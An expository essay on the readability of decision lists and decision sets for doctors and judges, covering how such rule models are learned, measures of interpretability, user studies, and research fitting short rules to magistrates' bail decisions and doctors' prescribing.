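# Decision Lists for Doctors and Judges: Why They Are Thought Easy to Follow, and What the Evidence Shows

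## What decision lists and decision sets are, and what it means to follow one

A decision list is a predictive model written as an ordered series of if-then rules. To make a prediction about a patient or a defendant, for example, someone reads down from the top and uses the first rule that fits. A decision set has the same kind of rules without the order, so each rule is meant to hold by itself. People can write these models by hand, and computer programs can learn them from past records. Their appeal outside computer science rests on the claim that experts in a field can read and examine the rules directly, just as statisticians can. Yang and van Leeuwen (2024) make this claim in *Probabilistic Truly Unordered Rule Sets* and give health care and the courts as examples of places where it should matter.

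A rule is a statement of the form "if these conditions hold, then predict this outcome". A condition is one test inside a rule, such as "age is 50 or over", and a rule can join several conditions with "and". The default is the prediction for cases that no rule fits. Many authors call decision lists "rule lists" and decision sets "rule sets".

### An invented example

Suppose an emergency doctor has to decide whether a patient with pneumonia can go home. The list below predicts whether the patient will get worse within a week. It is made up and has no medical standing.

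1. If oxygen saturation is below 92%, then predict "worse".
2. Else if age is under 50 and the patient has no chronic illness, then predict "not worse".
3. Else if the patient is confused, then predict "worse".
4. Else predict "not worse".

A 34-year-old woman with no chronic illness and an oxygen saturation of 89% matches the first rule, so the prediction is "worse" and the reader stops there. The second rule also fits her and gives the opposite prediction, but it is not used because the first rule comes before it. A 71-year-old man with diabetes and an oxygen saturation of 95% matches none of the rules. His oxygen is too high for the first, he is too old and too ill for the second, and he is not confused. He therefore gets the default prediction, "not worse".

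To turn the list into a decision set, strike out every "else" and let the rules stand in any order:

- If the patient is confused, then predict "worse".
- If oxygen saturation is below 92%, then predict "worse".
- If age is under 50 and the patient has no chronic illness, then predict "not worse".
- Default, if no rule fits: predict "not worse".

Nothing changes for the man of 71, but the woman of 34 now satisfies two rules that contradict each other, so the set needs a tie-breaker. Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec (2016), in *Interpretable Decision Sets*, let the user choose one. In their experiments, they used the rule with the higher score on past cases. The score combines how often a rule is right when it applies with how many of the relevant cases it catches. In their datasets on bail, schools and medical diagnosis, between 14% and 22% of cases needed either the tie-breaker or the default.

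Yang and van Leeuwen object that a ranking of this sort reintroduces an order among the rules. Their example is an evening flight from a large hub airport in snow. One rule gives a 0.72 probability of delay for winter snow, and another gives 0.35 for evening departures from large hubs. If the snow rule ranks higher, the hub rule has an unwritten exception. They propose estimating the probability for such a flight from all past flights that fitted either rule, and steering the learning program towards sets whose overlapping rules give similar probabilities. This is tidier, but the combined estimate still appears in neither rule. A decision list has no such conflicts, but each line applies only if every line above it has failed, a condition not written in the line itself.

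### Trees, fast-and-frugal trees and points scores

A decision tree also asks questions in sequence, but both answers to a question may lead to further questions: "Is oxygen below 92%? If yes, is the patient over 75? If no, is the patient confused?" Letham, Rudin and colleagues (2015) point out in *Interpretable Classifiers Using Rules and Bayesian Analysis* that any tree can be turned into a list, and that any list is a tree that branches on only one side. *Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Using Meta-Predicates and Domain-Specific Languages* (2026) converts trees for classifying genetic variants into lists so that a user can see which rule produced the answer.

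A fast-and-frugal tree is a short sequence of questions, each of which can end the decision. In effect, it is a decision list with one condition per line. *FFTrees* (Phillips, Neth and colleagues, 2017) gives one for heart disease. If a scan of blood flow to the heart shows a defect, the patient is high-risk. If it does not, but the patient has chest pain of any of three types, the patient is low-risk. For everyone else, the decision depends on the number of major vessels visible on an X-ray test. The paper applies the tree to a 65-year-old woman with a normal scan, an atypical form of chest pain and one visible vessel, and it classifies her as low-risk after two questions. The paper then applies a logistic regression, which multiplies each measurement by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. This requires four measurements and a calculator, and it gives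 her a 70.7% probability of heart disease, which is high-risk at a threshold of 50%. The tree classifies her without using her vessel count, which raises her estimated probability in the regression.

A points score is a weighted sum simple enough to do in one's head. It adds points for each risk factor and compares the total with a threshold. Doctors use one called CHADS2 to estimate the risk of stroke in patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. As Letham and colleagues describe it, CHADS2 gives one point each for congestive heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and age 75 or over, and two for an earlier stroke, mini-stroke or blood clot. A 78-year-old with high blood pressure and none of the other conditions scores 2. Every item counts towards the total and one can make up for another, whereas in a decision list the first rule that fits determines the result and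 the rules below it are ignored.

Doctors also speak of clinical decision rules, which are short rules for patient care that medical researchers derive and usually test on patients. Such a rule may take the form of a list, a tree or a points score.

### How a program writes a list

Rivest (1987), in *Learning Decision Lists*, introduced decision lists to answer a question in machine learning theory, namely which kinds of concept a program can learn from labelled examples without needing too many examples or too much computing time. Rivest proved that decision lists can be learned this way if the number of conditions per rule has a fixed limit, and that they can express more than decision trees with the same limit on depth. Rivest was not designing an aid for doctors or judges, and readability became a selling point only later. The paper did, however, describe decision lists in a way that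 is easy to picture, as a general pattern with exceptions, in which the early rules cover the exceptions.

Rivest's learning method searches for a combination of conditions such that all past cases that satisfy it had the same outcome. It records that combination and its outcome as the next rule, deletes those cases, and repeats until no cases are left. This works when the data are clean. Medical and court records are not, since two patients with identical entries may have different outcomes, and Rivest left noisy data as an open problem.

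Later programs therefore accept some errors and put a price on length. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, give each candidate list a score, and the lowest score wins:

score = share of past cases predicted wrongly + λ × number of rules

The constant λ (lambda) is the amount each rule adds to a list's score, where lower is better. At λ = 0.01, an extra rule adds as much as getting another 1% of the cases wrong. If a list of three rules gets 33% of cases wrong and a list of four gets 32.5% wrong, their scores are 0.36 and 0.365, so the shorter list is preferred although it makes more mistakes. Every rule in the best list must also decide at least 1% of the cases, because removing a rule that decides fewer would lower the score by more than the added mistakes could raise it.

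There are too many possible lists to try them all. The program, CORELS, first collects candidate rules and then builds lists from the top down. When the opening rules of a list already score worse than the best complete list so far, it discards every list that begins with them, because later rules cannot undo the errors of earlier ones. The final list is provably the best for the past data and the given candidates, but it may not be the best for new cases. On records from Broward County, Florida, CORELS produced three rules and a default. The list predicts a new arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, else if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, else if the person has more than three priors. Otherwise, it predicts no arrest.

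The rules in a list can also give probabilities. Letham and colleagues used a program that favours short lists to build such lists from the records of 12,586 patients with atrial fibrillation. The rules could use any of more than 4,000 drugs and conditions. One list has six rules and a default. Its first rule covers patients over 60 with paralysis of one side of the body, whose risk of a stroke within a year is 58.9%. For patients who match none of the six rules, the risk is 8.7%.

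Keeping a decision set short can make it slightly less accurate. Lakkaraju and colleagues ran their program for decision sets, which also penalises overlap between rules, on medical records with and without the terms that reward short rules and few of them. Without those terms, the average rule grew from about three conditions to nearly seven, and accuracy rose from 61.2 to 63.6, on a scale where 50 is guesswork and 100 is a perfect ranking of cases. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that such a trade-off must exist, and argues that for tables of meaningful facts like these, simple and complex models often perform about equally well. Both can be right, since a small loss on one dataset does not show that the trade-off always exists. But whoever builds a decision set still has to decide how much accuracy, if any,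 to give up for fewer and shorter rules.

### A list that is the model, and rules about some other model

In every example so far, the decision list is the model, so the rule the doctor reads is the rule that produced the prediction. Researchers call such a model inherently interpretable. They can also use a model too complex to read to make the prediction, then produce a simplified account of it, called a post-hoc explanation. That explanation may itself be a decision list, or it may be an attribution explanation, which shows how much each input raised or lowered the prediction.

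Rudin argues that a post-hoc explanation, which is a simplified account of a complex model, must be wrong in some cases, because if it always matched the model, nobody would need the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time misdescribes it in one case out of ten, and the reader can't tell which one. An explanation can also match the model's predictions while relying on different factors. Suppose a model predicts re-arrest from age and criminal record, both of which correlate with race in the data. A rule based on race might reproduce most of the model's predictions, and a judge who read that rule would wrongly believe that the model used race.

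The argument is sound about faithfulness, but it does not show that a judge or doctor will understand the faithful list any better than the unfaithful one, because the two can look identical on paper. Letham and colleagues describe a borderline case. Their most accurate stroke predictions came from averaging over a large number of lists. They concede that this mixture is no longer interpretable, and they suggest showing the user a few of the lists as example explanations. Those lists are readable, but none of them is the model that makes the predictions. Doctors who succeed with such rules in an experiment have shown that they can read rules, but not necessarily that they understand the model.

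### Five things "easy to follow" can mean

Computer scientists sometimes measure readability with a formula. *SR4-Fit* (2026) presents a new program for learning rules and computes a "Rule Understandability Score" from how stable, compact and complex the rules are. The score is useful for comparing programs, but it is calculated without involving any readers. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues argue that researchers should judge interpretability by what people can do with a model. For decision lists, there are at least five things to look at.

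Following a model can mean applying it to a case, as with the two pneumonia patients above. An experimenter can test this by describing a patient and asking participants what the model will predict.

Describing a whole class of cases is harder than applying the model to one case. The pneumonia list predicts that patients will be fine if their saturation is at least 92% and they are either free of confusion or both under 50 and free of chronic illness. Someone who can apply the list correctly to any single patient may still be unable to give that description. Lakkaraju and colleagues tested the two skills separately. They asked people to write a paragraph describing all patients with a given disease, and to answer true-or-false questions, such as whether a respiratory illness and smoking were enough to be sure of lung cancer.

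Another task is spotting a mistake. Imagine a man of 30 with no chronic illness and normal oxygen who is badly confused. The second rule applies to him, so the list predicts "not worse" without checking for confusion. A doctor should question that prediction, which takes medical knowledge as well as careful reading. Researchers call it over-reliance when a doctor accepts a wrong prediction.

Willingness to use the model is an attitude, and it need not match the model's quality. *The power of simplicity* recounts how doctors at a Michigan hospital received a chart of some 50 probabilities and a pocket calculator to help them decide which patients with chest pain needed the coronary care unit. The instrument allocated patients better than the doctors had, but they disliked it because they did not understand it. People can also like a simple list and then misapply it.

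Finally, a doctor or judge may decide better with the model than without it, which is the result patients and defendants have reason to care about. This depends on how good the model is, what the doctor or judge already knew, and whether they depart from the model at the right moments.

Success at one of these does not guarantee success at another. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,800 laypeople, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Everyone saw the same predictions, but the model used either two facts about each apartment or eight, and its workings were either visible or hidden. People who saw the workings of the two-fact model were the best at guessing its output. But they followed its predictions no more closely than the others did, even though the model was more accurate than they were. In the first experiment, people who could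 see the workings were worse at correcting the model when it badly overpriced apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms. This difference nearly disappeared when a note on the screen pointed out that these apartments were unusual, which suggests that the extra detail had distracted people. The model was a weighted sum and the participants were not professionals, so a doctor using a four-line list might do better or might make different mistakes.

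## The argument from structure: why short rules should be readable, and how "else" complicates them

Computer scientists have based their case for the readability of decision lists mainly on the lists' form, and much less on tests with readers. Lakkaraju and colleagues noted in 2016 that earlier work tended to call any rule-based model interpretable simply because a person could parse it. The form has advantages over a weighted sum, but it also has a drawback, because the word "else" changes the meaning of every line after the first.

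### The case for short rules

According to Letham and colleagues, a decision list provides a reason for each prediction. Their opening example estimates the chance that a passenger survived the sinking of the *Titanic*:

1. If the passenger was an adult man, then 21%.
2. Else if the passenger travelled in third class, then 44%.
3. Else if the passenger travelled in first class, then 96%.
4. Else 88%.

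The second line of the decision list explains why a girl in third class has an estimate of 44%. A logistic regression has no single line that explains her estimate, because every term contributes to it.

The conditions are also facts that experts already record. Letham and colleagues' stroke list opens with a line on paralysis. The next lines, with the stroke risk for each, cover cerebrovascular disorder, which indicates an earlier stroke (47.8%); a mini-stroke (23.8%); a narrowed carotid artery (15.8%); altered consciousness in a patient over 60 (16.0%); and age 70 or under (4.6%). A doctor can see without statistics that signs of past strokes come first, with the most severe at the top.

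The list is also short. Letham and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that people can handle only a handful of items at once, and they set their program to aim for lists about as complex as CHADS2. It produced lists of seven lines. CHADS2 has five risk factors and its successor has eight, and doctors can work out both scores by hand. Wang and Rudin (2015), in *Falling Rule Lists*, imagine physicians in poor countries carrying such models on laminated cards. They agree with Greg Ridgeway of the US National Institute of Justice that a readable model in use is better than a more accurate one that goes unused.

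The format is familiar as well. Wang and Rudin compare it to how a physician might check for signs of the most serious diseases first, then milder ones. If-then rules in ordinary language were also the basis of the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, which were among the first successful AI programs.

An expert who disagrees with a list can point to the exact rule they think is wrong. Lakkaraju and colleagues expect doctors and judges to criticise and refine a model they can read. Letham and colleagues add that many different lists often predict about equally well, so an expert who dislikes one can choose another. But having several good lists weakens the claim that a list gives the real reason for a prediction. If two equally good lists apply different rules to the same patient, they give different reasons for much the same prediction, and neither reason has a better claim to be the real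 one.

An expert also can't delete a line without recalculating every line below it, because Letham and colleagues' program estimates the risk on each line only from the patients who reach it. If a cardiologist deleted the mini-stroke line, a 60-year-old who has had a mini-stroke but has none of the other conditions would fall under "age 70 or under: 4.6%", a figure that comes entirely from people with no recorded mini-stroke.

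### Lists in which the risk falls

The lines of an ordinary decision list need not be in order of risk. In the stroke list, the estimated risk rises from 15.8% to 16.0%, falls to 4.6%, then rises to 8.7% for everyone else. Wang and Rudin also require the estimated risk to fall from each line to the next, and they call the result a falling rule list.

They built one from the records of about 8,000 patients at a US hospital, none of whom had a history of readmissions, to predict who would be readmitted within 30 days. The program could choose from more than 30 facts about each patient, and it used seven.

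| Line | Patient has | Risk of readmission | Patients on this line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bed sores and missed appointments | 33.3% | 770 |
| 2 | Need for palliative care and for maximum care | 28.4% | 278 |
| 3 | Frailty, neglect or malnutrition, and missed appointments | 24.6% | 337 |
| 4 | Bed sores | 19.8% | 308 |
| 5 | Suicidal or violent thoughts, and missed appointments | 18.2% | 291 |
| 6 | Need for maximum care | 13.8% | 477 |
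| 7 | Missed appointments | 6.0% | 1,127 |
| 8 | Mood problems | 4.5% | 1,325 |
| Default | None of the above | 0.9% | 3,031 |

Ward staff who can follow up only the riskiest patients can stop reading the list after three lines. In the hospital's data, those lines cover 17% of the patients and more than half of the readmissions.

The falling order also makes each line safer to read out of context. A patient who has missed appointments either stops at line 7, with a risk of 6%, or has already stopped at an earlier line with a higher risk. The model therefore gives every patient who has missed appointments a risk of at least 6%, whatever else is true of them. The lines of the *Titanic* list can't safely be read alone in this way, because "first class: 96%" badly overstates the chance of survival for a man in first class.

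Still, a minimum can be far from the typical case. The four lines that mention missed appointments cover 2,525 patients, and about 18% of them came back, three times the figure on line 7. The fixed order can also reduce accuracy somewhat, because the program has to reject any list in which the risk rises, however well it predicts. Wang and Rudin expected this loss and found it on some datasets, but found little or none on this one.

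### What "else" leaves out

Readers can easily misread a line by forgetting the ones above it. For example, Letham and colleagues say their *Titanic* list rates a passenger as more likely to die than survive "because he or she was in the 3rd class". That is only part of the reason, since the first line has already covered all the men and this one applies only to women and children.

Lakkaraju and colleagues make this their main objection to decision lists. They print the following list for diagnosing patients, in which BMI and the number of doctor visits are on a rescaled range:

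1. If the patient has a respiratory illness, smokes and is aged 50 or over, then predict lung cancer.
2. Else if the patient is at risk of depression, then predict depression.
3. Else if BMI is at least 0.2 and the patient is aged 60 or over, then predict diabetes.
4. Else if the patient has headaches and dizziness, then predict depression.
5. Else if doctor visits are at least 0.3, then predict diabetes.
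6. Else if the patient has a disposition to tiredness, then predict depression.
7. Else predict diabetes.

The third rule looks as if it needs two facts. Written out in full, it is:

*If it is not the case that the patient has a respiratory illness, smokes and is aged 50 or over, and the patient is not at risk of depression, and BMI is at least 0.2, and the patient is aged 60 or over, then predict diabetes.*

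A careful reader can shorten this a little. Everyone aged 60 is also over 50, so the first exclusion only needs to mention smokers with a respiratory illness. But the reader has to notice that, and the number of exclusions grows further down the list.

Lakkaraju and colleagues add that later rules cover ever narrower groups, a particular problem when there are several possible diagnoses. Common diagnoses tend to get the first rules, and a rare disease may get a narrow rule near the end or no rule at all. When they ran Letham and colleagues' program on records covering six diseases, the list had no rule for either of two rare blood cancers. Their own program for decision sets favors sets with at least one rule per disease, and its set covered all six.

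### Counting the conditions

To measure how readable a decision set is, Lakkaraju and colleagues define four properties:

- **Size** is the number of rules.
- **Length** is the number of conditions in a rule.
- **Cover** is the group of past cases that satisfy a rule's conditions, whatever their actual outcome.
- **Overlap** is the group of past cases that satisfy two rules at once: overlap(r, r′) = cover(r) ∩ cover(r′).

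They treat a set as easier to read when its size, length and overlap are small. Cover is there mainly to define overlap. For a decision list, they change the definition of length. The length of each rule includes the conditions of all the rules above it, because the reader has to rule those out first. Applied to the list above, this gives:

| Rule | Conditions as printed | Conditions including earlier rules |
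|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 |
| 5 | 1 | 9 |
| 6 | 1 | 10 |
| Average | 1.7 | 6.7 |

The decision set printed beside this list has seven rules with an average of 2.6 conditions. The list's rules are shorter on the page, but much longer when the conditions in earlier rules are counted too. If a list has *n* rules with *k* conditions each, the average length counted this way is *k*(*n* + 1)/2, which grows with the number of rules, while the average for a set stays at *k*.

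The same thing happened in their main comparison, on the full medical records. The decision set had 12 rules with an average length of 3.17, and the list had 11 rules with an average length of 8.46. If the list's rules were all about equally long as printed, then by the formula they had only about 1.4 conditions each, so the set's shorter average came entirely from counting the earlier rules in the list.

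Other measures favour the list. Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2020), in *Computing Optimal Decision Sets with SAT*, prefer to count every condition in the model once, because a program that minimises only the number of rules can produce very long rules. By that count, the printed list has 10 conditions and the printed set has 18. Overlap also favours lists, which by definition always score zero because each case belongs only to the first rule that fits it.

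### One patient at a time

The right measure depends on the reader's task. Counting the earlier rules makes sense for someone who wants to describe everyone with a given diagnosis. Depression, for example, appears on three lines of the printed list. The model predicts it for patients who do not fit the lung cancer rule and are at risk of depression. It also predicts depression for patients who fit neither the lung cancer rule nor the first diabetes rule, and who have either headaches with dizziness or a disposition to tiredness with few doctor visits. Few people would get that from a quick reading. Lakkaraju and colleagues care most about whether readers can describe a diagnosis this way, and they tested this on 47 students.

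A doctor using a decision list for a single patient can stop at the first rule that fits. *Optimal Decision Lists using SAT* (Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2020) measured how this affects "explanation size" on 71 public datasets. For a decision list, explanation size is the number of conditions from the top to the rule that fits, plus one for the prediction. For a decision set, it is the size of the rule that fits, or the sum of the sizes if conflicting rules fit, or the size of the whole model if none does.

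When the models had to match the past data perfectly, sets needed an average of 3.3 items of explanation and lists needed 7.0. When the programs could give up some accuracy for brevity, the result reversed, with 2.1 for lists and 3.4 for sets. But the second comparison has little bearing on lists for doctors, because its lists averaged only 2.4 items in total, fewer than the three in a list with a single one-condition rule and a default.

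Stopping early also saves less work than expected if most patients are at low risk. In the readmission list, 38% of patients reach the default. A doctor who checked each condition in turn would check about ten for the average patient, but several conditions repeat, so the doctor never needs more than seven facts.

With a decision set, the doctor can't safely stop at the first match, because another rule may disagree with it, as in the pneumonia example. In the set that Lakkaraju and colleagues print, a 62-year-old smoker with a respiratory illness and a BMI of 0.25 fits one rule for lung cancer and another for diabetes. In the list, the first rule decides the diagnosis. Conflicts like this partly explain why their sets needed a tie-breaker or the default in 14% to 22% of cases.

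*On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva, 2025) tested well-known programs for learning rule sets and found that they commonly produce sets whose rules can contradict each other. It also shows that when a set has no such contradictions, a person can work out by hand which facts guarantee a prediction. Lists have a different weakness, the final "else", which gives no reason for its prediction except that no earlier rule applied. In Lakkaraju and colleagues' medical data, 18% of patients reached the list's "else".

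Even when a line does fit, it may not contain the best reason for the prediction. *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* (Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2021) defines an explanation as a smallest group of facts about a case that guarantees the prediction, whatever the other facts are. In the invented pneumonia list, a healthy woman of 34 with an oxygen saturation of 95% and no confusion matches the second rule, so the apparent reason for "not worse" is that she is young and has no chronic illness. Those facts do not guarantee the prediction, because low oxygen would overturn it. They are also unnecessary, because any patient with normal oxygen and no confusion gets "not worse" at any age and in any state of health.

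Anyone can work this out for a four-line list. For lists in general, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva prove that finding such an explanation is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast for every list. Their program still found explanations quickly for the kinds of lists people use in practice. A computer could therefore print the shortest sufficient reason beside each prediction, but the doctor would then be reading both the list and an explanation of it.

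### Whether readability is worth a loss of accuracy

Even a readable list may be the wrong choice if a more complex model predicts better. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, doubts that simple models can replace complex ones where the complex ones excel. Grote's examples of simple models are decision trees and logistic regression, but the argument applies equally to decision lists. The major advances in reading medical images came from deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, and Grote thinks a tree is unlikely to match those networks. The case for short rules suggests why, since it depends on conditions that mean something to a doctor, and the brightness of one pixel in a mammogram does not. Outside imaging, Grote mentions models that predict kidney failure from health records using more factors than a person could weigh.

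Grote does not conclude that hospitals should accept models nobody can read, since complex models can rely on accidental features of their data. Several models that detected Covid-19 in chest X-rays used text markers, the edges of the image or the position of the patient's shoulders, and such models may fail at another hospital. Grote would choose a model that people understand reasonably well and that works steadily in different places over one that does brilliantly under some conditions but can go badly wrong. Grote favours a compromise, a neural network with readable parts, though this is still far more complex than a four-line list. One example compares a suspicious area in a mammogram with typical cases and shows the radiologist which regions it used.

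Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) go further in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, arguing that a readable model may sometimes be better for patients even if it is less accurate. They are answering the philosopher Alex John London, who called a blanket preference for simpler models "simply a lethal prejudice". London pointed out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. In his view, whether a treatment or model works matters much more for patients than whether their doctor can explain it.

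Hatherley and colleagues reply that accuracy is not always what doctors most want. In one study, some pathologists wanted a program only to draw their attention to suspicious areas, which they would then judge for themselves. More importantly, a prediction helps a patient only if someone acts on it. People often reject a program's advice even after seeing it perform well, especially if they are experts in the field or the program's workings are hidden. Even if doctors' preference for readable models is a prejudice, it gives designers a reason to build models that doctors will use.

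Invented figures show what this argument requires. Suppose doctors alone are right in 75% of cases, a complex model in 90% and a decision list in 85%. If doctors follow the complex model half the time and otherwise rely on their own judgement, they will be right in 82.5% of cases. If they follow the list 90% of the time, they will be right in 84%, so the less accurate model does more good. The list does more good only if doctors follow it more than 75% of the time. If they followed both models equally often, the complex model would do more good and London would be right.

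Hatherley and colleagues claim only that such cases can occur, but don't identify a hospital where one has. They also cite a study of citizens' juries that gives London some support, since the jurors were less inclined to put interpretability ahead of accuracy in health care than in other fields. The calculation assumes that doctors ignore each model at random. A list would do better than these figures if reading it helped doctors spot its mistakes, and worse if a plausible-looking rule led them to accept a wrong prediction.

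## Evidence from past records: how judges and doctors decided, and how short rules would have done

Past records provide real figures in place of invented ones like these, and researchers have used them in two ways. Psychologists have asked whether judges and doctors already decide by asking a few questions in a fixed order. If so, a decision list might suit the way they work. Statisticians and computer scientists have taken records that include the outcome, such as a stroke or a missed court date, and calculated how well a short rule would have predicted it.

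### Bail decisions in two London courts

Dhami (2003), in *Psychological Models of Professional Decision Making*, compared two models of 342 bail decisions from two London courts. When an English court adjourns a case, the magistrates can release the defendant with or without conditions, or order custody. Dhami counted conditions and custody as punitive. One model was a weighted sum of 25 facts about the case. The other was the matching heuristic, in effect a decision list that tests one fact per line. Every line predicts a punitive decision, and if no line applies, the model predicts a non-punitive one.

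Leiser and Schatzberg (2008), in *On the complexity of traffic judges' decisions*, describe how to build the heuristic from one part of the records and test it on the rest:

1. Give every fact two possible values, such as "has a previous conviction" and "has none".
2. For each fact, choose the value that will count as a reason to be punitive. Dhami chose the value with the larger number of punitive decisions.
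3. Rank the facts by how often defendants with the chosen value received a punitive decision.
4. Try the model with only the top fact, then with the top two, and so on. Keep the number of facts that best reproduces the decisions.
5. For a new case, go down the ranking and stop at the first fact that has its chosen value. Predict "punitive". If none of the facts has it, predict "not punitive".

On new decisions, the heuristic was right 91.8% of the time in one court and 85.4% in the other. The weighted sum was right 86.3% and 73.4% of the time. The heuristic also needed only about three of the 25 facts per case. The useful ones were the decisions of other officials, namely the police, the prosecution and the previous bench. A list built on them could read:

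1. If the prosecution opposed bail or asked for conditions, then predict "punitive".
2. Else if the previous bench imposed conditions or custody, then predict "punitive".
3. Else if the police imposed conditions or custody, then predict "punitive".
4. Else predict "not punitive".

Dhami described the judges as "passing the buck". The law expects them to weigh the case for themselves, and the earlier decisions they relied on were not significantly related to the characteristics of the case.

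The London records were part of a larger project, the doctoral thesis *Bailing and jailing the fast and frugal way* (Dhami, 2001), in which individual magistrates also decided hypothetical cases. The heuristic again predicted decisions better than weighted sums did, and a single fact typically determined the decision. Some magistrates used facts that the law on bail mentions, while others used facts about the defendant or crime control that it does not mention, and did not report these as influential. Most magistrates were somewhat inconsistent, and all were highly confident. So even if magistrates do use something like a short list, they may not recognise it in writing.

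### Traffic judges in Israel

Leiser and Schatzberg looked for the same pattern in 639 closed cases from two traffic judges in a large Israeli town and did not find it. They attended about 60 trials to learn what the judges seemed to care about, then chose eleven facts, including the driver's age, earlier offences, whether anyone was hurt and whether the driver came to court. They combined the fine, licence suspension and prison term in each case into one index of severity and called the harsher half of the sentences punitive.

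Leiser and Schatzberg also changed two features of Dhami's method. Critics had pointed out that Dhami let the number of facts vary for the heuristic but made the weighted sum use all of them. Leiser and Schatzberg tested the weighted sum both with all the facts and with a variable number.

The other change was to use proportions instead of counts in step 2. Suppose a court sentences 400 men and 100 women, and gives severe sentences to 300 of the men and 90 of the women. Dhami's method would treat being male as the reason for severity, because more men than women received severe sentences. But a rule based on proportions would pick being female, because the court was severe with 90% of the women and 75% of the men. Using proportions raised the heuristic's success rate on new cases from 57% to 61%, compared with 50% for guessing.

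With these changes, the weighted sum did slightly better than the heuristic, but the difference could easily be due to chance. When Leiser and Schatzberg kept Dhami's way of choosing values, the weighted sum was clearly better. The heuristic still used far fewer facts, fewer than two on average, while the weighted sum used between six and nine in versions that selected which facts to use.

This study differed from the London study in that the judges were choosing sentences and the eleven facts did not include a recommendation from any other official. Such recommendations had made the London decisions so predictable. The severity index was also rough, because it gave fines, suspensions and prison equal weight, which Leiser and Schatzberg say the judges presumably did not. With a success rate near 60%, neither model captured much of how these judges decided, so the result is equally weak evidence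 against the heuristic and for the weighted sum.

Leiser and Schatzberg's study of two judges counts against a general claim that judges decide by short lists of single facts. One judge responded to combinations of facts, such as an Arab defendant who did not attend the hearing, and the other showed no sign of this. Knowing which facts best predicted one judge's severity was almost no help in identifying those that best predicted the other's. A list that matched one judge's habits would therefore have been unfamiliar to a colleague in the same town. Leiser and Schatzberg wanted to compare their models with the judges' own accounts, but both judges declined to discuss how they decided.

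### Doctors' prescribing

It has been hard to tell whether the heuristic or the weighted sum better describes doctors' decisions. Dhami and Harries (2001), in *Fast and frugal versus regression models of human judgement*, found that the two fitted doctors' prescribing decisions about equally well. Smith and Gilhooly (2006), in *Regression versus fast and frugal models of decision-making*, favoured the heuristic for prescribing in depression, but Leiser and Schatzberg say that their own results do not support this.

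Backlund, Bring and colleagues (2009), in *Improving Fast and Frugal Modeling in Relation to Regression Analysis*, reanalysed two earlier sets of doctors' judgments, one on drugs for high blood fats and the other on diagnosing heart failure. Logistic regression fitted the judgments slightly better than the heuristic. In the drug task, the heuristic's most important facts often counted as reasons to prescribe when they were reasons not to under treatment guidelines. When Backlund and colleagues allowed for how common each value was, this problem went away and the fit in the drug task improved. Much as in the example of the 400 men, a model can predict many of a doctor's decisions correctly and still get the doctor's reasons backwards.

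The evidence that doctors use few facts is stronger than the evidence that they use them in order. Evans, Harries and colleagues (1995), in *General practitioners' tacit and stated policies*, gave 35 family doctors around Plymouth in England descriptions of 130 imaginary patients with raised cholesterol, and asked how likely they were to prescribe each one a cholesterol-lowering drug. Each description gave 13 facts, with values generated at random by a computer so that one fact rarely predicted another. The researchers could therefore fit a weighted sum to each doctor's ratings and estimate the influence of each fact separately. Afterwards they asked the doctors which facts had mattered.

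Based on the published counts, the doctors said they had used about ten facts each on average, but only about four per doctor had a statistically detectable effect on prescribing. For example, 31 of 34 doctors said that a family history of heart disease made them more likely to prescribe, but this effect was detectable in only seven of 33. Some smaller effects may have gone undetected, but probably not enough to explain the whole difference.

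The doctors also disagreed with one another. A patient's smoking made 11 of them less likely to prescribe and 3 more likely, and had no detectable effect on the other 19. Some of the 11 thought treatment was wasted on a smoker, and others hoped to use the drug as an incentive to quit. Evans and colleagues concluded that weighing so many risks was too complex to do by intuition, and they called for clear guidelines and decision aids. Their conclusion supports giving doctors a rule on the grounds that doctors do not already follow a good one.

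Doctors' use of shortcuts also seems to depend on the setting. *Heuristic thinking in the workplace* (2022) looked for left-digit bias in primary care, meaning a tendency to treat a patient of 60 as much older than one of 59. When doctors saw unfamiliar patients who wanted immediate care, they ordered more diagnostic tests once the patient had passed a birthday such as the 60th. The paper found no sign of this bias when doctors had clear information and a continuing relationship with the patient. A model fitted to a doctor's decisions in a walk-in clinic might therefore describe the same doctor badly in an ordinary practice.

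### Why matching past decisions is not enough

Harries (1995), in *Judgement Analysis of Patient Management*, calls weighted-sum models of doctors' decisions "paramorphic", meaning that they describe how much each fact appears to influence the result, though the doctor may not actually multiply or add anything. The same caution applies to the matching heuristic, because nobody in the London study observed a magistrate asking one question and stopping once it was answered.

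Different ways of thinking can produce the same decisions. If a magistrate and a prosecutor both weigh the charge, the criminal record and the defendant's home life in every case, they will usually agree. A list that starts with the prosecutor's request will then predict the magistrate's decisions very well, even if the magistrate ignores the request. Dhami had some evidence against this explanation, since the earlier decisions were not significantly related to the characteristics of the case. But prosecutors and magistrates may both have responded to something missing from the records, such as how the defendant behaved.

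Even if a list correctly describes how magistrates decide, that doesn't show they should decide that way. Magistrates who followed a tool built from the London list would do what the police and prosecutors had already asked for. The tool would be easy to follow and would agree with most of the magistrates' past decisions, but it would add nothing to the judgment of the officials it copied.

According to *The power of simplicity*, doctors at the Michigan hospital that tried the chart and pocket calculator had been sending about 90% of patients with chest pain to the coronary care unit, partly to protect themselves against lawsuits. Only about 25% needed to go. The rule "send everyone" would have matched about 90% of the doctors' decisions, but it would also have sent about three patients to the unit unnecessarily for every one who needed it.

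Harries and Dhami (2001) wrote in *On the descriptive validity and prescriptive utility of fast and frugal models* that people's judgments can be described as fast and frugal, but that it was not known whether people succeed by judging that way. To find out whether a rule works well, researchers have to compare its predictions with what happened to the patients or defendants.

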